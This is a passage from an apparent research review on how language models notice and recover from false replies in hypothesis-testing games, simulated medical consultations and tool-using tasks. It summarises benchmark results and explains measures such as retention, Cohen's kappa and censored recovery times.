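| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 21 | 36 | 40 |

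The prompts raised these models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. The five models without written reasoning improved less with Think-in-Opposites, from 19% to 25%, and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

Models that tested against their guesses more often generally solved more games, but the frequency of these tests can't fully explain success. Switching on written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, while the share of tests against its guess fell from 33% to 12%. Think-in-Opposites helped QwQ-32B solve more games, though that share barely changed.

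Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed when prompted with Think-in-Opposites, so that it would behave similarly without the prompt. The effect carried over to competition mathematics. When told its answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries, the trained model solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original. A 32-billion-parameter version showed no significant gain.

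### When a positive test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better described as a positive test strategy, in which people test cases that should fit their current hypothesis. Whether such a test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule, as the table shows for the rule "animal".

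| Hypothesis | How it relates to "animal" | Tests that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Too narrow | Three fish (they fit the rule but not the hypothesis) |
| Living thing | Too broad | Three trees (they fit the hypothesis but not the rule) |
| Carnivore | Partial overlap | Three meat-eating plants, or three grazing animals |
| Mineral | No overlap | Three gemstones, or three dogs |

Only a positive test, which tries a case that fits the hypothesis, can refute a hypothesis that is too broad. Refuting one that is too narrow, as in Wason's task, requires a negative test, which tries a case that should not fit.

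*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a game in which the items first shown also fit narrower rules than the correct one. The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), when the rule is "animal". It has 20 turns to test further sets of three items or guess the rule, and a wrong guess does not end the game. Each of 12 models played 100 games, and GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%. Only 27.3% of its tests were positive, compared with between 66% and 82% for models without written reasoning, the best of which solved 41%. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78).

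Bertolazzi and colleagues also had a model classify how each hypothesis related to the rule, so that they could count the tests that refuted a hypothesis. The share ranged from 18.0% of tests for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. After refuting a hypothesis, the player still has to think of a better one. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had considered a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letters, at some point.

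### The feedback in these games is true

Both rule games were designed so that only the player's hypothesis could be wrong. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), which separates choosing questions from tracking beliefs, likewise assumes that the environment's feedback is deterministic. A player in such a game should drop a hypothesis as soon as a reply contradicts it. But if replies can be false, a player who does this may discard a correct hypothesis. For example, a player who correctly suspects "increasing numbers" would drop the idea after trying 1-2-3 and hearing a false "no".

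Asking questions that could rule out the leading hypothesis is still useful when answers may be false, because such questions can also expose a false answer that supported it. Claude's question about medication did this in the meningitis case. But the questioner then has to weigh the new reply against the earlier ones, and success in these games does not measure that skill.

*FALSIFYBENCH* contained some false feedback by accident, because a language model judged whether the items fitted the rule, and its judgements were about 85% to 95% accurate for most models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game. If one judgement in ten is wrong, about 65% of games with ten judgements contain at least one error. Many of the games they counted as error-free therefore probably contained errors, which would hide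 much of the harm that false feedback does.

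## What helps a model go back

A questioner sometimes has to change course even though every reply was true, because it asked a useless question or made a mistake in its reasoning. Recovering in these cases is easier than recovering from a false answer, and comparing the two shows how much of the difficulty comes from the falsehood.

### After a wasted question

MT-InfoSeek, the set of tests in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, contains problems in which the questioner needs several facts to work out the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, but any two of those questions may not be enough. In the logic problems, the model asks about one fact per turn for up to ten turns. A run succeeds if the collected facts determine the answer, even if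 the model then answers wrongly, so the score measures only the model's questioning.

To measure recovery on logic problems that required two or three facts, the researchers compared runs in which the model's first question asked for a needed fact with runs in which the first question did not but the second did. The success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other for all 14 models, and within five points for 12 of them. However, a statistical test ruled out a loss of 10 points for only eight models on the two-fact problems and seven on the three-fact problems. In a second set of problems, about gene regulation, recoveries were rarer and the pattern was weaker.

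The comparison leaves out runs in which the model missed twice or stopped after the first miss. It therefore shows that a model loses little if it corrects itself at once, but not how often models recover from a poor start. On the three-fact logic problems, a model's success correlated with the number of turns it took (0.66) but hardly at all with the quality of its first three questions (−0.05).

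Models that considered asking for a needed fact in their written reasoning before the first question, but asked something else, were more likely to ask for a needed fact on the second turn and to succeed in the end. General remarks that more information was needed had almost no association with success. If the same holds after a false answer, having a specific alternative in mind, such as the tiger instead of the leopard, will help a model recover more than a vague sense that something is wrong.

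A model can easily recover from a wasted question because the question uses up only one turn and rules nothing out. This holds even with the answerer that the researchers call "adversarial", which replies truthfully but picks whichever permitted reply leaves the most answers open. They also tried random and cooperative answerers on the gene problems with four models, and runs with a late hit succeeded 0.89 to 1.09 times as often as runs with an early hit. They left noisy and inconsistent replies to future work.

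### Returning to an abandoned line of reasoning

Some tests insert misleading text into the model's reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took a problem that a model had already solved, cut off the model's written reasoning partway, and pasted in the first fifth of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then had to continue, and if it followed the pasted text, it would solve the wrong problem.

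On problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. The table shows that a model's usual mathematics score is a poor predictor of its ability to recover.

| Model | Usual mathematics score (%) | Recovery after the inserted text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 |
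| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

The position of the inserted text also mattered, with the most harm done when it came before anything the model had written. Models usually open by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this helps keep the rest of the reasoning on track. When they left the model's own first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which improved but stayed below 60%. Restating the problem is a remedy that takes little computation, and a questioner could do something similar by listing the original complaint and the replies so far before each question. If one of the replies is false, though, repeating it might make the error harder to correct.

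Training also affects recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models to imitate only correct solutions written by AM-Thinking-32B, but the small models still inherited its difficulty in recovering. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers, then raised their recovery scores by 15.3% and 28.9%, and their ordinary scores by 5.4% to 7.6%. Li and Goyal think this is probably because imitation shows a model only reasoning that went well, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them. They did not test this explanation.

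Mazes let researchers observe a single backward step. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two models to imitate maze solutions, then gave them reinforcement learning on further mazes. They placed each model in about 2,500 dead ends, where the only way to the exit was to reverse the last move, and measured the probability that it would do so. Reinforcement learning raised this probability from 0.007 to 0.154 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.065 to 0.169 for SmolLM3-3B.

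Even after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B had zero probability of going back in 1,824 of the dead ends. Given its overall average, the probability in the rest must have averaged more than 50%. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to back out of some dead ends quite reliably but left it stuck in most of them.

Saha and colleagues also inserted irrelevant steps into mathematical reasoning, much as Li and Goyal had. Adding reinforcement learning to an already trained model improved recovery by 5.5% for Qwen3-8B and 4.2% for Gemma 3 12B. The largest gap, 29.1%, was for Qwen2.5-32B, but the researchers compared two versions of that model with separate training histories, so other differences between them may have contributed.

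Reinforcement learning also narrowed the models' range of ideas. When the researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in mathematical solutions, the number of distinct approaches fell by an average of about two for Qwen3-8B and eight for Gemma. The narrower range mattered in the mazes. Qwen3-8B solved 13.0% of 500 mazes with reinforcement learning and 7.6% without it, but when the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the version without reinforcement learning solved 62.6% and the version with it only 39.2%. After a false answer, a questioner has to be willing to go back and also able to think of the candidate that the answer ruled out.

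These experiments provide only indirect evidence about false answers from an outside source. Unlike a dead end in a maze, a false reply is often hard to recognize. Text about another problem is also easy to spot, and the model can reread the real problem in the prompt. Rereading does not correct a patient's false answer, so the model has to ask for the truth, a step that none of these experiments included.

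### Wrong replies from a tool

Experiments with tools are closer to the subject of this report, because the model requests information and receives something false. Unlike most tests, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agent when it received correct evidence, wrong evidence or no evidence, with the same instructions and permitted actions. HotpotQA contains questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, FEVER tests whether the agent can tell if a claim is true, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, for which the agent had a calculator. The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

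| Task | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, wrong evidence led to worse results than no evidence, but being misled is not the only possible reason. In the two search tasks, the wrong evidence consisted of paragraphs from other pages, many of which had little to do with the search. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps under this condition, so many of its failures were probably searches that ran out of steps. The calculator is a clearer case of a false answer because it returned values off by roughly 10%. It gave the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated the calculation, so asking again could not help.

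Pages that were on topic but lacked the needed facts lowered scores almost as much as irrelevant pages did. When every search led to such a page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA.

The result changed when only the first search was corrupted. If later searches returned correct pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 in the clean run and 22.3 with no evidence, so it kept about three quarters of the benefit of searching. This condition is the most like a single misleading answer, and it suggests that even a small model can often recover if it keeps asking and all the later answers are true. But in a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search caused a large share of this model's total losses. That analysis used a different measure of success, but the two results are still hard to reconcile. GPT-4o performed much better with a single corrupted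 search.

The agents' expressions of doubt did not indicate that they would recover. Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words in runs that failed, and it often expressed doubt while continuing to follow the misleading pages.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple remedies. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points, depending on the model and the share of corrupted replies. They also added a filter that ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two replies were similar. With 70% of replies corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8.

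The filter never let a corrupted reply through, so missed errors cannot explain these results. One problem is that it also discarded good replies. When 30% of replies are corrupted, two independent replies are both good 49% of the time, close to the 51% of searches the filter passed. In another 42% of cases, exactly one of the two replies should have been good, but the filter discarded both. A third search would often have shown which one to keep.

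The other problem is that rejecting a reply helps the search only if the questioner can get the fact some other way. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA with no evidence, so it had almost nothing to fall back on when the filter rejected a reply. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 73 of the 300 questions from memory. With 70% corruption, the filter raised its success on those questions by 27.4 percentage points and slightly lowered it on the others. A doctor who stops believing a patient also has little to fall back on, because general knowledge does not reveal what that patient has taken.

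### Making the check compulsory

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested whether models check a wrong result when they can. They gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and secretly replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. In nearly all the corrupted runs, they replaced the first result.

The study compared four policies. Under one policy, the model received no prompt or tool for checking. Under compulsory reflection, the model had to review its reasoning and tool results after submitting an answer, then submit again. The other two policies made checking optional. In the first of these, the model could call on a fresh copy of itself, which saw the problem and the disputed result but none of the reasoning. In the second, it could use a tool that tested the result by another method, such as substituting a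 solution back into the equation.

| Policy | Haiku 4.5, correct (%) | Sonnet 5, correct (%) | Runs with any check (%) | Clean runs in which a model distrusted a correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 72.4 | 81.5 | – | – |
| Compulsory reflection | 100 | 100 | 90.9 | 3.2 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 0 |
| Optional second method | 79.3 | 84.6 | 74.5 | 0 |

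The first three numeric columns cover runs in which the model received a wrong result. The column on checks combines the two models. A check could be anything from repeating the calculation to calling the reviewer. The models called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs and the second-method tool in 19 of 55.

Under the optional policies, models that checked in some way gave the right answer in 76 of 78 runs, while those that didn't were right in 12 of 31. Checking may not have caused the difference, because models may check mainly when an error is easy to see. But the results suggest that the optional policies fell short because models often didn't check. Kraishan's agents, described earlier, noticed no more problems when instructed to check every result. Compulsory reflection may have worked better because it was a separate step that the model could not skip.

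The perfect scores probably overstate what reflection would do for a questioner. In one run, Sonnet 5 called a tool to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It calculated that the answer should be 16, repeated the call and got 16. In another, Haiku 4.5 received only one solution to a quadratic equation, noted that there are usually two, and found the other by factoring. The models could recognise these errors unaided, but a doctor can't work out by reflection whether a patient takes haloperidol. A mistaken patient might also give the same false answer again, whereas the corruption affected only one call, so the model received the right value in the 11 runs in which it simply repeated the request under compulsory reflection.

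The last column of the table gives the false-distrust rate, which is how often a remedy makes a model doubt good information. Under compulsory reflection, each model did this in one of 31 runs (3.2%), and neither error changed the final answer. With so few runs, the true rate for either model could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%, and the difference from the optional policies could be chance.

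### Keeping the score in a program

The remedies so far rely on the model to remember and weigh the replies. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to do this instead. The game is a version of Battleship on an eight-by-eight grid with four hidden ships. A Captain may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots, and a Spotter who sees the whole board answers the questions. When people played, the Spotters answered 92.5% of questions correctly, so false answers arose naturally.

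The program assumes that each answer is false with probability ε = 0.1. There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, too many to examine one by one, so it keeps a weighted sample. The language model proposes up to ten questions and translates each into a short piece of code, which the program runs on every sampled board to see what the true answer would be. If p is the probability of a true "yes", the question is worth

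h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

bits, where h is the same measure of uncertainty as in the theory of random errors. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply the Captain will hear, and the second is the part that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. The program picks the question with the highest value, which can be at most 0.53 bits. After the reply, it reweights the boards by Bayes' rule.

The program can also choose the shots, always firing at the square most likely to contain a ship, and decide when to stop asking questions and fire. The table gives the targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found (1 is perfect).

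| Captain | Model alone | Program picks questions | Program picks shots | Program picks both | Program also decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 | – |

Better questions alone hardly helped. When the program chose Llama 4 Scout's questions, they averaged 0.47 bits of information instead of 0.24, but the model's targeting score rose by only 0.026. Like Qwen3-8B in the city-guessing game, it obtained the information without using it. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the program, perhaps because it already reasons in a similar way.

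Much of the improvement in shooting did not come from the answers. A program that asked no questions and fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, about the same as the human players (0.615). The contribution of questions and answers is therefore best measured as the rise from 0.614 to 0.764 or 0.782.

It is also unclear how much the allowance for false answers contributed. GPT-5 played the Spotter in these games, and in a separate test it had answered 94% of the human players' questions correctly. At that rate, a 15-question game would have about one false answer. Grand and colleagues report no comparison with ε = 0, where the program would have ruled out boards permanently after each reply.

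The method also worked in a second game, Guess Who?, where the player had eight questions to find one of 100 characters. Llama 4 Scout's success rate rose from 30.0% to 72.4% and GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 90.0%. Most of the gain probably came from making better use of true answers rather than from correcting errors, because eight questions leave little room for correction. If one answer could be a lie, even an ideal questioner could guarantee success only with 28 or fewer characters.

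Adding the full method to a weaker model cost less than using a stronger one. For 54 games of Battleship, the method raised the cost of running Llama 4 Scout from $1.20 to $1.44 and that of GPT-4o from $35.06 to $50.82. GPT-5 alone cost $143.83, and both assisted models beat it in about two thirds of matched comparisons. However, they used almost all of their 15 questions, while GPT-5 asked about eight. If a patient or customer is answering, the extra questions may matter more than the price of the computation.

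The method is hard to use elsewhere, mainly because it needs a list of possibilities. A programmer can write code that generates valid boards, but nobody has code that generates everything that might be wrong with a patient. Belief-state prompting avoids this requirement by telling the model to track the probabilities itself, but in the tests with an unreliable vision model it mainly helped the strongest questioner.

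### When a check is worth its price

On the three-fact logic problems in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, GPT-5 collected enough information in 95.5% of runs, and in 81.5% of runs it kept asking questions after it had enough. Gemini 3 Flash collected enough in 40.5% of runs and kept asking in 27.0%. When answers may be false, some of GPT-5's extra questions could reveal a contradiction, though they look wasteful if every answer is true. A test that penalises every extra question therefore discourages the checking that recovery depends on.

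The value of a check depends on how often answers are false. About 10% of ten-question runs contain a false answer if 1% of answers are false, and about 65% do if 10% are false. At the lower rate, a compulsory check at the end would find no false answers in about nine runs out of ten, because there would be none.

False alarms depend on the same figure. Let s be the share of runs with a false answer, t the share of those in which the model becomes suspicious, and d the false-distrust rate. The share of suspicions that are justified is

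st / (st + (1 − s)d).

Suppose one run in ten contains a false answer and the model becomes suspicious in 90% of those runs. If it also becomes suspicious in 3.2% of runs without a false answer, the false-distrust rate of compulsory reflection, 76% of its suspicions are justified. At 26.8%, the rate at which Kraishan's agents reported problems in trials without a fault, only 27% are justified. If 65% of runs contained a false answer, 86% would be justified even at the higher rate. Any fixed level of suspicion, including the ε = 0.1 in Battleship, can therefore suit an unreliable answerer but do more harm than good with a reliable one. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each Spotter's reliability during play instead.

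The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the model does next. Asking a related question uses up one turn, but reversing a true answer may eliminate the target, which is the error the check was meant to prevent.

With people, a false alarm can also cause friction. In one of the human Battleship games, a Captain asked whether a ship was "on or before c6 or d6", and the Spotter answered yes. After a long run of misses, the Captain wrote "you lied" and asked about another row. The players swapped roles for the next game, and the former Spotter used a question to reply that nobody had lied. The ship was at A2, which the Spotter had counted as coming before C6. The Captain was right to doubt the earlier answer, but the problem was the wording of the question.

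## Measures of persistence and recovery

The final score of a Battleship game does not show when the Captain began to doubt a misleading answer, or how many shots the Captain had already wasted because of it. A final diagnosis has the same limitation. Researchers can measure several of the steps in between, but the same results can rank a model first or last depending on which measure they choose.

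### Accuracy lost

The simplest measures compare accuracy in the clean run, A₀, with accuracy after misleading answers, A₁. The loss is A₀ − A₁, and the share of accuracy kept is A₁/A₀. Both measures combine the effects of influence and recovery, since a model can keep its accuracy either because the misleading answer never influenced it or because it was misled and then recovered.

The table applies both measures to three of the doctor models in *MedDialBench*. The accuracies are percentages of correct diagnoses.

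| Doctor model | Cooperative patient | Fabricating patient | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 60.0 | 30.6 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 18.9 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 49.4 | 20.0 | 0.71 |

Gemini ranks first in accuracy with cooperative patients and second with fabricating ones, but last on both measures of loss. Qwen has the lowest accuracy in both conditions but loses less than Gemini. Accuracy with fabricating patients, where GPT-5.4 leads, is the more useful measure for a hospital whose patients may invent symptoms. Loss is more useful for studying robustness, because it accounts for differences in ordinary diagnostic skill.

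Measuring the loss in percentage points makes weak models look better than they are, because they have little accuracy to lose. With two wrong answers in BrainKing, Vicuna-7B lost 14.8 points and Claude 2 lost 17.1, but Vicuna-7B kept only 54% of its clean accuracy while Claude 2 kept 80%.

### The same cases with and without the false answer

Overall accuracy can hide changes in both directions. A model may fail cases that it solved in the clean run and solve others by luck. If it solves *a* cases in both conditions, *b* only in the clean run and *c* only with misleading answers, the share of cleanly solved cases that it still solves is

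retention = a / (a + b).

The share of accuracy kept is (a + c)/(a + b), which is higher than retention whenever c is above zero. Retention is therefore the better measure of recovery, but it can't be calculated from two accuracy figures alone. Gemini solved 77 of the 85 cases with cooperative patients and 51 with fabricating ones. If all 51 were among the 77, its retention was 66%. If the 51 included the eight cases it had missed with cooperative patients, its retention was 56%. Qwen's retention could be anywhere between 27% and 71%.

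*MedDialBench* measures how often doctors fail when a patient shows two difficult behaviours, counting only cases that the doctor solved with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone. Doctors failed 35% to 44% of these cases when one of the behaviours was fabrication, compared with 11% to 16% for the other pairs.

Part of any such loss is due to chance. Suppose a model solves every case with probability 0.8. In a second clean run, it will solve only 80% of the cases it solved in the first, even without false answers. If its retention with false answers is 60%, they account for only 20 of the 40 points lost. A second clean run provides this baseline. The same caution applies to *AMIGO*, the game with pictures of dresses, where Wang and Mahjoubfar calculate recovery from disturbed replies only for games that the model won in the clean run.

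Repeating each case also shows whether a model's recoveries are spread across all cases or concentrated in a few. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) stopped models partway through mathematics problems, asked for an immediate answer, and also let the model continue reasoning from the same point four times. When the immediate answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B reached the right one in 26.6% of the continuations. If every wrong answer had the same chance of being corrected, at least one of the four continuations would have succeeded in 71% of cases. At least one succeeded in only 35.7%, so the model corrected some errors regularly and most of them in none of the four continuations. Many of the immediate answers were probably wrong only because the model had not finished reasoning.

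### BrainKing's persistence flag

Accuracy also does not show whether a losing player stayed on the false path to the end. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this directly. GPT-4 read the transcript of each BrainKing game and marked it 1 if the player only followed the misleading direction and never returned to the right path, and 0 otherwise. If fᵢ is the mark for game i and there are n games, the persistence rate is

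P = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n.

The flag concerns backtracking, and a lower rate is better. But Chen and colleagues print the scores in a row called "Recognize" and cite the high values for GPT-4 and Claude 2 as a sign that these models can rethink. They must therefore have reversed the coding, so that the printed score is 100 × (1 − P).

The figures would make no sense if the score were the percentage of games in which a model persisted on the false path. GPT-4 scored 75.0 and won 68.4% of its games, so it would have won at least 43.4% of all its games while following only the misleading direction. BLOOM-7B, which scored 6.6, would be the model least often misled, although it lost more than 90% of its games.

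| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Recognize" score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| Claude 2 | 61.0 | 74.4 |
| BLOOM-176B | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Falcon-180B | 37.2 | 67.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 32.3 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 13.8 | 35.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.9 | 20.5 |
| BLOOM-7B | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.0 | 28.9 |

The accuracy figures match the condition with three wrong answers, although hard mode has two. The numbers are the two scores, not correlation coefficients as the caption says. The correlation between the two rows is about 0.90, so the models rank in much the same order by the flag as by accuracy.

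The score exceeds accuracy for nine of the eleven models, which means that players often returned to the right path and still lost. Falcon-180B must have done so in at least 30.2% of its games. The score is lower than accuracy for BLOOM-176B and BLOOM-7B. According to GPT-4's marks, these two models won at least 2.8% and 2.9% of their games, respectively, after following only the misleading direction. Either they made lucky guesses or GPT-4 marked the transcripts incorrectly.

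A mark of 0 also covers very different games. It applies to a player that followed the false path for ten questions and then returned, to one that ignored the false answer, and to one that never received a false answer. It could also apply to a player that broke the rules with its first question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is complex and partly subjective. Separate marks for "never influenced", "influenced and returned" and "influenced and stayed" would remove much of the ambiguity.

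### Blaming a false answer for an error

*MedDialBench* instead uses a judge model to label a wrong diagnosis "misled" if the patient's false information caused it. The label covers both being influenced and failing to recover. Qwen3-Max did the labelling, and Gemini 3 Pro served as a second judge on 220 consultations. The two agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct (κ = 0.882), but only moderately on whether false information caused the error (κ = 0.469).

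Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

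In an invented example, two judges read 100 consultations. Both apply the label "misled" to 16, neither applies it to 63, the first judge alone applies it to 10, and the second alone to 11. They therefore agree on 79%. The first judge uses the label for 26% of consultations and the second for 27%, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.26 × 0.27 + 0.74 × 0.73, or 61%. κ is therefore (0.79 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.46, almost the same as in *MedDialBench*. The second judge confirms only 16 of the first judge's 26 "misled" labels.

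Many researchers call a κ between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement among doctors, uses these bands but calls them arbitrary.

To choose a judge, Luo and colleagues tried three models on 15 consultations they had labelled by hand, and revised the judge's instructions seven times. All three models were right about every diagnosis, but on the "misled" label Qwen3-Max scored 100%, Gemini 3 Pro 80% and GPT-5.1 20%. GPT-5.1 recognised errors caused by withheld information but missed those caused by fabrication. The instructions thus counted withholding as a way of being misled, although the published definition mentions only false information. A perfect score on 15 consultations is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

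A falsehood caused an error only if the doctor would have been right without it. A transcript records only the consultation that happened, so a judge who reads it has to imagine how the consultation would have gone without the falsehood. Qwen misdiagnosed 30.6% of cases even when patients cooperated, so it would probably have made some of its errors with fabricating patients anyway. A doctor may also cite a headache the patient invented when explaining its diagnosis, even though a missing fact caused the error.

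Clean runs give a better estimate of the total number of errors due to misleading answers. If E₀ is the error rate in the clean run and E₁ the rate with misleading answers, the extra errors make up a share (E₁ − E₀)/E₁ of all errors in the run with misleading answers. This share is 76% for Gemini, 52% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Qwen. To identify which errors were the extra ones, researchers would have to rerun a consultation several times with the false answer corrected and everything before it unchanged.

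### Questions needed to return

To measure how quickly a model backtracks, let T be the number of questions after the false answer until the model's best guess is the target again. T distinguishes a model that recovers in two questions from one that needs ten, but it has no value for runs that end before the model recovers. Leaving those runs out makes slow models look fast. BrainKing instead counts every unfinished game as 30 rounds, which makes the average depend on an arbitrary number.

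Statisticians treat such runs as *censored*. If a run reaches its question budget six questions after the false answer, all that anyone knows is that T is greater than six. The run counts among those still on the false path up to that point and then leaves the calculation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use this method for the opposite event, the first wrong answer from a model that began with a right one and then faced up to eight rounds of pressure. Applied to recovery, their formulas are

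h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t) and S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Here h(t) is the chance that a model still on the false path returns at question t, and S(t) is the share still on the false path after t questions.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs, three return after two questions, so S(2) is 0.70. One reaches its budget after three questions without returning. Two of the remaining six return after four, which brings S(4) to 0.70 × 4/6, or 0.47. The last four reach their budget after six. By this estimate, nearly half of the runs are still on the false path after four questions. Averaging only the five runs that returned would give 2.8 questions and make recovery look quick.

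A run that ends in a wrong guess should stay in the calculation as one that never returns, rather than being censored like a run that exhausts its budget. Censoring assumes that the run would have gone on to return at the same rate as the others, but a model that stops early and guesses "leopard" has stopped because of the false answer. If the run that ended after three questions had ended in a wrong guess, S(4) would be 0.50.

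### The probability placed on the target

The belief behind a best guess may shift over several turns before the guess itself changes. If researchers have a list of candidates, they can use Bayes' rule, as in the card game, to calculate the probability p(s) of each candidate s given the replies so far. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., 2026) handles vaguer questions, such as whether an animal is cute, by having GPT-5 estimate how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each candidate. The calculation also treats each answer as independent evidence, so its probabilities would be too extreme if a patient kept up a false story.

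This calculation gives the probability that the answers support, which may differ from what the model believes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measure the model's belief with a multiple-choice question after each piece of evidence. They read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, and they repeat the question with the options in rotated positions because models tend to favour certain positions. If m(s) is the model's probability for s, the gap between the two beliefs is

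distance = ½ × (sum of |m(s) − p(s)| over all candidates).

A distance of 0 means that the model's belief exactly matches the one the evidence supports, and 1 means that the two do not overlap. The gap helps locate a failure. If the replies favour the target but the model's belief does not, the questions were good enough and the model failed to use the replies. If neither favours the target, the model needed to ask better questions.

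Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models, partly by showing them up to 100 flips of a biased coin. Small models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often became too sure. Scoring only the final answer would usually miss both mistakes, because the model still picks the more likely side.

Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. The alternative is to ask for a best guess after every turn, as *BED-LLM* (2025) does in Twenty Questions. The guesses stay out of the conversation that the questioner sees, so they cannot affect later questions. This matters even more in a test of recovery, because asking for a best guess might prompt the model to reconsider.

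In a medical test by Kriz and colleagues, a small model asks a truthful simulated patient five questions. GPT-5 then reads the conversation and gives a probability for each possible answer, so the result measures only the small model's questions. Training the small model with games of Twenty Questions about diseases raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties outside its training. The average probability on the right answer rose from 72.8% to 78.1%. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, fell from 0.227 to 0.157, where 0 is perfect.

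### False alarms

A model could do well on all these measures by doubting everything. The false-distrust rate, part of the noticing stage, guards against this by measuring the share of clean runs in which the model treats a true answer as false. Chu and colleagues report a similar pair of figures for further reasoning, which repaired 26.6% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and made 1.4% of its right ones wrong. Given both rates, further reasoning raises accuracy when more than 5% of the immediate answers are wrong.

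### One invented transcript, scored

In this invented game, the player starts with four possible targets: a tiger, a lion, a leopard and a jaguar. The target is the tiger, and only the first reply is false. The fourth column gives the tiger's probability calculated from the replies, with ε = 0.1. The last two columns give the model's own probability for the tiger and its best guess. The tester collects both outside the conversation.

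| Question | Reply | Is the reply true? | Tiger, from the replies | Tiger, according to the model | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it have a spotted coat? | Yes | No | 5% | 4% | leopard |
| 2. Does it live wild in the Americas? | No | Yes | 8% | 2% | leopard |
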